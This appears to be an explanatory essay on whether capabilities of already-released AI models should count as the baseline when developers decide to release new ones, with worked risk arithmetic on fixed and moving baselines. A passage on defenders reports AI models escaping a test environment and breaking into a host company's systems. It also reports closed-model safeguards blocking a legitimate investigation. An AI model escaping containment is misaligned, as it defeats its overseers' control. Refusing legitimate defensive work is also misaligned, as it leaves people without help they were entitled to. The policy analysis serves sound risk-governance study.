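# Whether capabilities already released in public AI models should count in decisions about releasing new ones

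## How capability thresholds and baselines work in release decisions

In a release decision, an AI developer decides whether to make a new model available, to whom, and with which safeguards. For the most capable models, the decision depends partly on whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by coaching a person with little training through producing a pathogen, or by finding ways into well-defended computer systems. As safeguards against such misuse, the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers, and watch accounts for suspicious use. It can also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the other protections.

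Since 2023 many developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out in advance how they will decide whether to release a model. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or restrict release.

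Developers judge whether a new model would help an attacker by comparing it with a baseline. Someone who wants to build a weapon already has textbooks, search engines and many AI models that anyone can use or download. A fixed baseline excludes recent AI and is often defined by the tools available in a named year. A moving baseline consists of the most capable models already available, so it rises as more capable models are released. Two developers with identical test results can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold because one counts public models and the other does not.

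### From a threat to a release

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management in general into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. AI developers follow roughly this order. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is detailed enough to follow step by step. In May 2026, OpenAI still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

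OpenAI applies a baseline before anyone tests a model, when it decides which risks its framework will track. The framework is reserved for severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A tracked risk must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must be immediate or beyond remedy. The risk must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI's example of existing tools is what was available in 2021. The three tracked areas are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research.

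The company sets two thresholds in each area. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. A model at the "Critical" level opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would provide. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

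OpenAI then runs automated tests, with scores set in advance as warning signs, and can follow them with slower work such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. Testers try to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. They use the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should also retrain the model as an attacker might. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better techniques.

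Some tests measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with the model than without it. According to METR, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Experimenters also choose a baseline in such trials when they decide what the people without the model may use.

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, then reads the results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group weighs all the evidence, including how much it trusts the tests, rather than relying on a single score, and it may ask for more evidence. If it decides that the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. The group then recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

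A developer can still release a model that has crossed a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates the threshold for dangerous capabilities from a later test of whether the model is acceptable to deploy with safeguards in place. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) A developer can also release a model with limited access, for example by reserving some capabilities for vetted users.

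Much of a release decision depends on judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. These scores describe documents and may not match what the companies do, but they explain why an outsider who has read a company's framework often cannot predict its release decisions.

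### When the tests do not settle the matter

A developer may be unable to tell whether a model near a capability threshold has crossed it. Under a precautionary rule, the developer treats the threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out. It must therefore show that the model is safe enough for ordinary protections before relying on them.

Anthropic applied such a rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). A model would cross the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to apply the protections if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had ruled out the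 need for ASL-3 for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections. It said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

Because of the provisional rating, Anthropic ran classifiers, which are separate filtering systems, on the model's inputs and outputs in real time, and accepted that they would sometimes block legitimate questions. It also put more than 100 security controls around the weights, including limits on the flow of data out of its systems, which would slow a thief trying to copy such a large file. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun work on the standard in anticipation of future models, although Sonnet 3.7 did not require it.

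OpenAI reasoned in a similar way two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks with a browser and other tools. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, gave the same account to Fortune (2025). OpenAI used almost the same wording for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

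In cybersecurity, the first such rating came in February 2026. OpenAI had judged an earlier coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be very capable but below High, and predicted that models would soon reach that level. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model had reached it, so it activated the High safeguards, again without definitive evidence. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was more definite in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The rating alone doesn't show whether a developer has found a dangerous ability or has been unable to rule one out.

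OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed from one of these states to the other within a month. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. A model reaches that level in either of two ways:

- It finds previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them, without human help.
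- It devises and carries out new attack strategies against well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it moved from doubt to a positive finding. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra far outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and used two previously unknown flaws that it discovered along the way. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. This is OpenAI's account of its own model, though the finding ran against its commercial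 interest in a quick, unrestricted launch.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model two days later. It had planned to give the most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to a wider group of defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the new safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. So even at the framework's highest level, the decision was as much about how to release the model as whether to release it.

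### Marginal risk, absolute risk and the choice of baseline

Absolute risk is the total risk that exists, while marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that marginal risk is usually easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence for estimating their total probability, whereas a tester can compare two groups of people or two models directly. But a figure for marginal risk means little unless its author names the baseline.

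Williams and colleagues list several baselines in use:

- **Human performance.** The tester compares the model with what people achieve on the same task.
- **An earlier state of the world.** The comparison is with the tools or models of a given year.
- **The developer's own previous model.** OpenAI used this one when it reported Astra's results beside those of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **A competitor's model.** The developer asks what its model adds to one that another company has already released.

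OpenAI's High threshold for AI research combines a human standard with a dated baseline. A model reaches it when it has the same effect as giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' position in 2024.

For decisions about models already in public use, it matters whether the baseline is fixed or moves. Wording collected by the Frontier Model Forum and METR shows that the companies had made different choices by 2025.

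| Developer | What the new model is compared with | Kind of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (biology and chemistry, High) | Tools available in 2021 | Fixed |
| Anthropic (policy of mid-2025) | The situation in 2023 | Fixed |
| Google DeepMind (weapons) | A world without generative AI | Fixed |
| Microsoft | Tools and information now available, including open-weight models | Moving |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | Moving |
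| Amazon | Other public research and existing tools | Moving, if "tools" includes AI models |

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it or enforce safeguards on it. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or licenses.

The fixed baselines in the table are not equivalent. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a 2023 baseline includes it but a 2021 baseline does not. Anthropic used another baseline when it said its ASL-3 protections aim to prevent help beyond what is possible "without large language models". These differences matter less as models improve, because an early chatbot and no chatbot both fall far behind the model under test.

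Other thresholds involve no explicit comparison. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity describes what a model can do, and a rival's release would not change whether Astra can do it. Public models could still have mattered earlier, when OpenAI asked whether the category of risk was net new, but the company gives 2021 as its example of a baseline year for that question.

### A worked example

Suppose a novice who tries to make a certain weapon succeeds 1% of the time without AI, 4% with the best public model and 5% with a new model, and the developer's threshold is an increase of 3 percentage points.

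The new model adds 5 − 1 = 4 points over the fixed baseline, which crosses the threshold, but 5 − 4 = 1 point over the moving baseline, which does not.

The two answers differ by exactly what the public model already contributes:

*increase over no AI (4) = increase over the public model (1) + increase the public model already gives (3)*

More testing of the new model cannot remove that difference, because both calculations use the same 5%. The choice of baseline also doesn't change the absolute risk. If 1,000 such novices each tried with the new model, 50 would succeed, whether the developer attributed 40 of those successes to its model or only 10.

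With the moving baseline, a series of models could each add a single point and never cross the threshold, even as the total kept growing. With the fixed baseline, every later model at least as capable as the public one will cross the threshold, even if it adds nothing to what people can already do.

Under the precautionary rule, the developer also has to account for uncertainty in its measurements. Suppose tests put the new model's success rate between 3% and 6%. The increase over the fixed baseline of 1% is then between 2 and 5 points, so the developer cannot rule out crossing the threshold. If a public model's rate is known to be exactly 4%, the increase over that model is at most 2 points, and the developer can rule out a crossing. But the public model's rate is also an estimate. If it could be anywhere from 2% to 5%, the new model might add as much as 4 points, and a crossing is possible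 again. A developer that applies the precautionary rule with a moving baseline therefore needs good measurements of two models, one of which may belong to someone else.

### Two places where public models can enter

Public models can affect a release decision through how the threshold is defined, as in the example, or through which safeguards the developer requires once a model crosses it. A framework may leave public models out of the threshold's definition but still consider them when setting safeguards.

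In biology, OpenAI's framework defines its High threshold by comparison with 2021, so more recent models don't count in the baseline. When the Safety Advisory Group later judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it does consider the existing risk from other developers' deployed models that exceed the threshold, along with any public evidence of how those developers protect them. The framework also contains a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when another developer's comparable model has weaker ones. The Frontier Model Forum found the same approach in Anthropic's mid-2025 policy, which used a fixed baseline to assess the model before safeguards and allowed the company to reconsider its safeguards in light of what others had done.

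The invented figures show why a developer might accept this arrangement. Suppose the new model has crossed the threshold against the fixed baseline, and the developer's safeguards prevent it from giving novices any harmful help. A novice can still turn to the public model, and if that model is unprotected, his chance of success is 4%. The safeguards have then lowered his chance from 5% to 4%, rather than to 1%. OpenAI makes the same point in general terms, writing that another developer's unprotected release could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards".

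The same fact about a public model has a larger effect when a developer uses it to decide whether a new model crosses a capability threshold than when it uses it to choose safeguards. In the first case, the developer can conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold, so the stronger safeguards never become mandatory. In the second, the developer has already accepted that its model is dangerous by its own standard and is deciding how much protection to provide. Outsiders also have more to examine in the second case. OpenAI has committed to publishing information about its safeguards for models beyond the High threshold, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

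Only the second way was available for Astra, because the Critical threshold in cybersecurity does not depend on a comparison with other models. OpenAI did not use that way in announcing the release. On 1 September, it said that Astra's own safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and it did not cite what other companies' models could already do.

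## The case for counting models that are already public

Suppose a developer withholds a model because it could help a novice make a weapon, while a model that gives the same help is already free to download. The novice downloads the public model instead, so withholding the new one does not change his chance of success, but people who wanted it for honest work go without it. Those who favor counting public models conclude that a developer should judge a new model by what it adds to the help already available. This is a moving baseline, because the available help changes as other models are released.

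Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues gave an early statement of the principle in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They would call a capability dangerous only if access to it significantly raises the risk of harm "relative to what was attainable without access to the model". If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, an assessor should ask how much easier the model makes the job. They noted that OpenAI had assessed GPT-4 this way. They spend most of the paper arguing for regulation, including government-enforced safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models, so some people who favour restrictions also accept the principle.

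### What the argument assumes

The argument has three premises:

- **Equal capability.** The public model helps with the harmful task at least as much as the new one would.
- **Equal access.** People who would misuse the new model can get the public one, and would turn to it if the developer withheld the new one.
- **No added harm from a second source.** Having two models that give the same help is no worse than having one.

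The invented figures from the previous section show how the first two premises work together. A novice succeeds 1% of the time without AI, 4% with the public model and 5% with the new one. Let *s* be the share of novices who would switch to the public model, and assume the rest would carry on without AI. In percentage points, withholding the new model then prevents:

*(5 − 1) − s × (4 − 1)*

The first part is the increase over the fixed baseline, and the second is a discount for what the public model already contributes. Withholding the new model prevents 1 point of harm if everyone would switch to the public model (the moving-baseline figure) and 4 points if nobody would (the fixed-baseline figure). The table gives the results for 1,000 novices and adds a case in which the two models are equally capable.

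| Share who would switch | Successes prevented if the public model's rate is 4% | Successes prevented if the public model's rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 0 |
| Half | 25 | 20 |
| None | 40 | 40 |

The argument needs both equal capability and equal access, because the discount is the product of the two. A developer could prove that two models perform identically and still not know whether withholding its own would protect anyone. Williams and colleagues give reasons to doubt that every attacker would switch to the public model. An attacker may not know that it can help, or may find an open-weight model hard to run. A later section covers the evidence on how often attackers do switch.

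Neither premise has to hold perfectly. If withholding a model would prevent only a little harm, the developer can weigh that harm against the benefits of release, although small increases in harm can add up over many releases.

The premise about a second source follows from the other two when an attacker uses one model at a time. It fails if an attacker can combine models with different strengths, a possibility that Williams and colleagues take seriously. It also fails for accidents, because more people receive bad health advice if two chatbots give it than if only one does. A defender of the argument can avoid both problems by limiting it to deliberate misuse of a single model.

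Even if all three premises are true, they imply only that withholding the model is useless. The conclusion that the developer should release it requires a further premise, that withholding it has some disadvantage.

A developer that trails the leaders can use this argument more easily than the leaders can, because a leading model may have no public equal. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay about the 2026 dispute over open-weight models, put the best of them about six months behind the best closed models.

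### GPT-2, the first case

OpenAI faced an early version of this question in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company announced it in February but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

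By August, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news summary of the company's report that month. The November edition of the report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes what some of them did. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his replication but changed his mind after talking to researchers. The software company Salesforce released its own large language model.

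The idea that withholding had become pointless played only a small part in OpenAI's explanation of its November release. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its original plan so that other developers could learn from a complete staged release. Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, attributed the company's confidence to minimal evidence of misuse, the benefits they had seen and what they had learned from outside partners. Their summary of the reasons does not mention rival models.

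The counterfactual argument appears in OpenAI's discussion of threats. OpenAI wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated actors could replicate the results even if it held the model back. But it attributed this to its own earlier decisions to describe GPT-2 and release the smaller versions. On this evidence, comparable models supported a decision that OpenAI was already inclined to make. The company also had an interest in presenting staged release as a success, so it may have understated how much the copies influenced its decision.

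A model that people can replicate is less available than one they can download. The people OpenAI saw discussing misuse online had little technical understanding, and few could have trained a copy of GPT-2. Most would have needed a copy that somebody else had published.

### Turning the argument into a method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out what someone would have to show before claiming that an open-weight model adds risk. They consider only deliberate misuse, and measure marginal risk against closed models or older technologies such as web search. Their framework has six steps, illustrated here with fraud by personalised email:

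1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst describes how the fraud would work, who would commit it and what resources they have.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** The analyst finds out how much of this fraud already happens without open-weight models.
3. **Establish the existing defences.** These include spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** If filters catch fraudulent emails equally well whoever or whatever wrote them, the model may add little. If it lets fraudsters get past the filters, it adds more.
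5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk.** New defences may include tools built with the same models.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Running a model may become cheaper, for instance, or criminals may adapt faster than expected.

The authors then applied the framework to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Six were incomplete.

| Misuse | Main gaps in the study |
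|---|---|
| Personalised email fraud | How well email services and operating systems already block it |
| Malware | How common such attacks already are, and any comparison with the internet or closed models |
| Disinformation | Whether anyone wants more of it, and what it costs to distribute |
| Biological weapons | What an untrained person could do without a model, using the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | More than a minimal comparison with closed models or other technologies |
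| Fake intimate images | A comparison with closed models or with tools such as Photoshop |

The seventh study, by Thiel and colleagues (2023), covered child sexual abuse material and completed all six steps. They found that less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, that most computer-generated material came from the open Stable Diffusion image models, and that people had disabled those models' watermarks. A study can therefore meet this standard and still find a serious added risk.

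Kapoor and colleagues stress that the gaps do not make the other studies wrong. Those studies had not shown an increase in risk, which is different from showing that there was none. The review therefore does not prove that open-weight models are safe. The authors' affiliations also matter. The lead authors worked at Princeton and Stanford, but others came from organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

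In two preliminary analyses, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for fake intimate images and low for automated discovery of software flaws. For the second judgement, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. OpenAI's 2026 finding that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws puts that assumption in doubt, although Astra is a closed model. Under the framework, an analyst would have to redo the assessment as models improve.

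The framework was not offered as a complete rule for release. It has no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot cover unforeseen dangers. It also does not specify a baseline, so an analyst could follow all six steps and compare a new model only with web search.

### The US government's version

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, took already released models into account when it advised the president on open-weight models. In its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology, including search engines and small AI models. It also had to come from future open-weight models and add to the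 risk from those already released.

The last condition amounts to a moving baseline. NTIA justified it by arguing that nobody can recall weights once they are widely available, so restrictions work best on unreleased models. The agency limited the condition mainly to policies that would restrict the release of weights. It also rejected the simplest version of the counterfactual argument, warning that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one. It wanted governments to use the comparison to avoid treating open-weight models more harshly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

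NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and measure how long open models take to match the leading closed ones.

The agency also identified a weakness in its own method. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that a model is dangerous may arrive only after its release. By then, that model is part of the moving baseline used to judge later ones. Developers can avoid this problem by testing their own models before release, but outside researchers can do so only if they have access.

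### Three companies' thresholds in 2025

Microsoft and Meta had urged NTIA to assess marginal risk. In February 2025 they and Amazon published safety frameworks that made comparisons with existing tools part of their own decisions. Williams and colleagues collected the wording that October. Developers revise these documents often (Google DeepMind published three versions between May 2024 and September 2025), so the 2025 wording may not reflect the companies' policies in late 2026.

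Meta set the most demanding test, basing its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it had identified. A model reached the critical level only if the scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, this test would not class a second model with the same dangerous ability as critical, because an attacker could use the first. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

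The same kind of test causes trouble in law when several parties contribute to one injury. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without that mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness the owners caused together.

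After testing what the model could do, Microsoft considered how much the model added to available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". It then decided whether the model had a dangerous capability and at what level. Open-weight models are the safest to count because their developers cannot withdraw them later.

For weapons and offensive cyber operations, Amazon asked whether a model gave material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Search was its only example, so it is unclear whether other AI models count.

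### What withholding costs defenders

The other half of the argument is that withholding models has downsides. Technology companies made this point most prominently in July 2026, in a group that Fortune (2026) reported was led by Nvidia and Microsoft. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, asked US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 signatories by 2 August and read the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits.

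The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also argue that open-weight models let many teams look for and fix flaws, while relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". For open-weight models, that raises the difficulty NTIA described, because evidence of harm may arrive when it is too late to recall the weights.

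Supporters had a recent example from earlier that month, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that when Hugging Face tried to investigate, safeguards on advanced closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, blocked the work because they misclassified it as an attack. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models that it could run itself.

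Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter within days. He thought it "at least as likely" that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have money at stake. Axios pointed out that Nvidia gains from every model that creates demand for its chips, while cheap open-weight models could reduce the profits of Anthropic and of OpenAI, which signed the letter anyway.

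The Hugging Face case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders. A developer could remove that obstacle without publishing weights by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers could deploy models selectively for defence. Nvidia countered, in a blog post quoted by Axios, that defenders must be able to run and adapt a model on their own machines when speed matters most.

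The claim that release helps defenders is also hard to reconcile with the premise that the new model is only as capable as public ones. If it is, defenders can use the public models and lose little when the developer withholds the new one. Hugging Face, for example, used models that were already available. Defenders lose most from withholding when the new model is better than anything public, but then attackers may gain from its release as well. Both claims can hold only if the new model matches public ones at causing harm but is better, cheaper or easier to use for other work. To show this, a developer would have to compare the models on useful tasks as well as dangerous ones.

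## The case for a fixed baseline without recent AI

A developer that uses a moving baseline can judge each of its releases correctly and still contribute to a total risk that nobody would have accepted in a single step. Each new model looks safe because it adds only a little to what people can already do, and it then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Supporters of a fixed baseline want developers to compare every new model with what people could do before recent AI, so that assessments capture the total increase in risk.

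Alaga and Chen (2025) made this argument in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. (Williams and colleagues cite it as *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*) Alaga and Chen call a fixed baseline "pre-AI" and a moving one "post-AI". They reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that the companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. A company that reports "little added risk" could therefore mean little more risk than in 2023 or little more than last month.

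Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. These recommendations do not rule out a moving baseline. The first two would help outsiders add up the increases in risk that different companies report. The third is harder to carry out because the total risk comes from many companies' models, and each developer controls only its own.

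The Frontier Model Forum calls the same process "risk creep". Its members include companies that use moving baselines, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. The Forum also describes a faster version, in which one irresponsible developer releases a dangerous model and raises the baseline for everyone else.

### Ten small releases

The table uses invented figures. A novice who tries to make a weapon succeeds 1% of the time without AI, and each release raises that chance by 1 percentage point. A model crosses the threshold if it adds at least 3 points to the baseline.

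| Release | Novice's chance of success | Increase over no AI (points) | Increase over the previous model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 3% | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 4% | 3 (crosses) | 1 |
| Fourth | 5% | 4 (crosses) | 1 |
| Tenth | 11% | 10 (crosses) | 1 |

The third release crosses the threshold when measured against the fixed baseline. No release crosses it when measured against the moving baseline, even though the chance of success reaches 11% after ten releases. At that point, 110 of every 1,000 novices who try would succeed, compared with 10 before the first release. If every developer had instead used the fixed baseline and put fully effective safeguards on the third model and all later ones, novices would have had help from only the first two models, and 30 would have succeeded.

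A developer can also stay below a moving threshold by taking smaller steps. A model that adds 4 points to its predecessor crosses the threshold, but two successive models that add 2 points each do not. David Scott Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, raised this problem in *marginal risk is bs*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that one could limit how fast each developer may add risk, but that he had not seen anyone propose it. Even that limit would apply to each company separately, so the total would rise by ten points if ten companies each added one point in a month.

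The steps may also grow. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warned that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". They reasoned that investment and the number of models released each year were both rising, but they did not derive the exponential curve. The invented series above rises in a straight line, but it would curve upwards if developers tolerated a fixed percentage increase instead of a fixed number of points. Ten releases that each raise the current chance by 30% would take it from 1% to about 13.8%, with the last release adding more than 3 points.

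In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give a reason to avoid percentages in such rules, which is that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also describe how US regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). The regulators later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the permitted total about the same.

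A limit on each AI release works like a limit on each hazard, except that nobody knows how many releases there will be. To keep the total increase below 3 points over ten equal releases, each would have to add less than 0.3 points, and that limit would shrink with every additional release.

Testers would struggle to detect such small steps. The standard formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of people a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting the first step in the table, from 1% to 2%, would take about 2,300 people per group, and detecting the tenth, from 10% to 11%, would take nearly 15,000. Detecting a rise from 1% to 4% would take only about 420 per group. Real trials use easier stand-in tasks, so their numbers would differ, but a comparison with no AI still gives testers a larger difference to detect.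 Raman and colleagues want developers to treat small measured increases as a reason to test further, but this helps only when the increase is large enough to measure.

It also matters whose models count. Koessler and colleagues thought that risk thresholds should usually refer to how much AI increases an existing danger. They left open whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company may count its own. If it may, a single developer could release all ten models in the table without crossing the threshold. Excluding its own models would not solve the problem, because two developers could take turns, each adding one point to the other's latest release. Anderljung, one of Koessler's co-authors, had earlier argued for counting what is already attainable in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the co-written 2023 paper that stated the counterfactual principle.

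The accumulation argument is about what a rule would permit, and its supporters do not claim to have measured a rise of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues listed as an open problem how to measure risk in a way that reveals a build-up across many developers. Citing Alaga and Chen, they warn that the total risk could rise gradually without being detected. If developers report only the last column of the table, outsiders cannot tell the first release from the tenth.

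### Several developers and one catastrophe

Krueger goes further than Alaga and Chen, objecting to marginal risk as an accepted basis for decisions that could kill millions of people, whichever models the baseline includes. He asks readers to imagine a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory's conduct would still be unacceptable if a second laboratory were equally careless.

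This example is less damaging to marginal reasoning than it first appears. If accidents at the two laboratories are independent, together they have a 1.99% monthly chance of starting at least one pandemic. The second laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the first, so it would fail a correct marginal assessment too. According to Williams and colleagues, biosecurity researchers do sometimes reason on the margin, and may regard one more laboratory working with a virus as a relatively small addition if several already do. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike developers of the most capable AI models.

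Krueger then argued that even a marginal assessment should worry AI developers. He reasoned that there are between three and ten leading developers, so the risk from each should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a third or a tenth of it is also unacceptable.

A commenter replied with a counterexample about superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to kill everyone. Each developer independently has an 80% chance of building it and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. Whichever developer gets there first decides what happens, because a safe system would prevent dangerous ones from arising later. With *n* developers, the chance of catastrophe is:

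*0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)*

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one developer succeeds, and 0.9 is the chance that the first system is unsafe.

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 points, bringing the total to 89.28%. An equal third of that total would be 29.76 points, about ten times as much. Krueger accepted that his estimate was too naive and added a footnote with two corrections. A catastrophe that two developers would each have caused can happen only once, so their risks do not simply add up. The risks are also linked because developers use similar technology, so if one system is unsafe, the others probably are too. However, he noted that additional developers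 may intensify competition and encourage all of them to take more risks.

His estimate remains reasonable when the risks are small and independent. If each of three developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 2.97%, and the last developer adds 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total.

The counterexample therefore shows that Krueger cannot rely on marginal assessments to reveal that each developer's share of the risk is large. But it strengthens his argument against approving a project because it adds little risk. Each of the three developers could truthfully say that its own withdrawal would lower the risk by only 2.88 percentage points. Those reductions add up to 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 points that no developer would attribute to itself, even though the whole 89.28% risk would disappear if all three withdrew. Courts faced the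 same difficulty with the asbestos mines discussed in the previous section.

The commenter agreed that such a calculation ignores the possibility of coordination. Krueger added that with so high a chance of extinction, even a selfish developer should not want to go ahead, so the problem is mainly getting everyone to stop together. Another commenter objected that nobody defends building advanced AI by saying its marginal risk is small; developers believe their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome. Krueger answered that he was criticizing the growing official use of marginal risk, whatever individuals believe about their own work.

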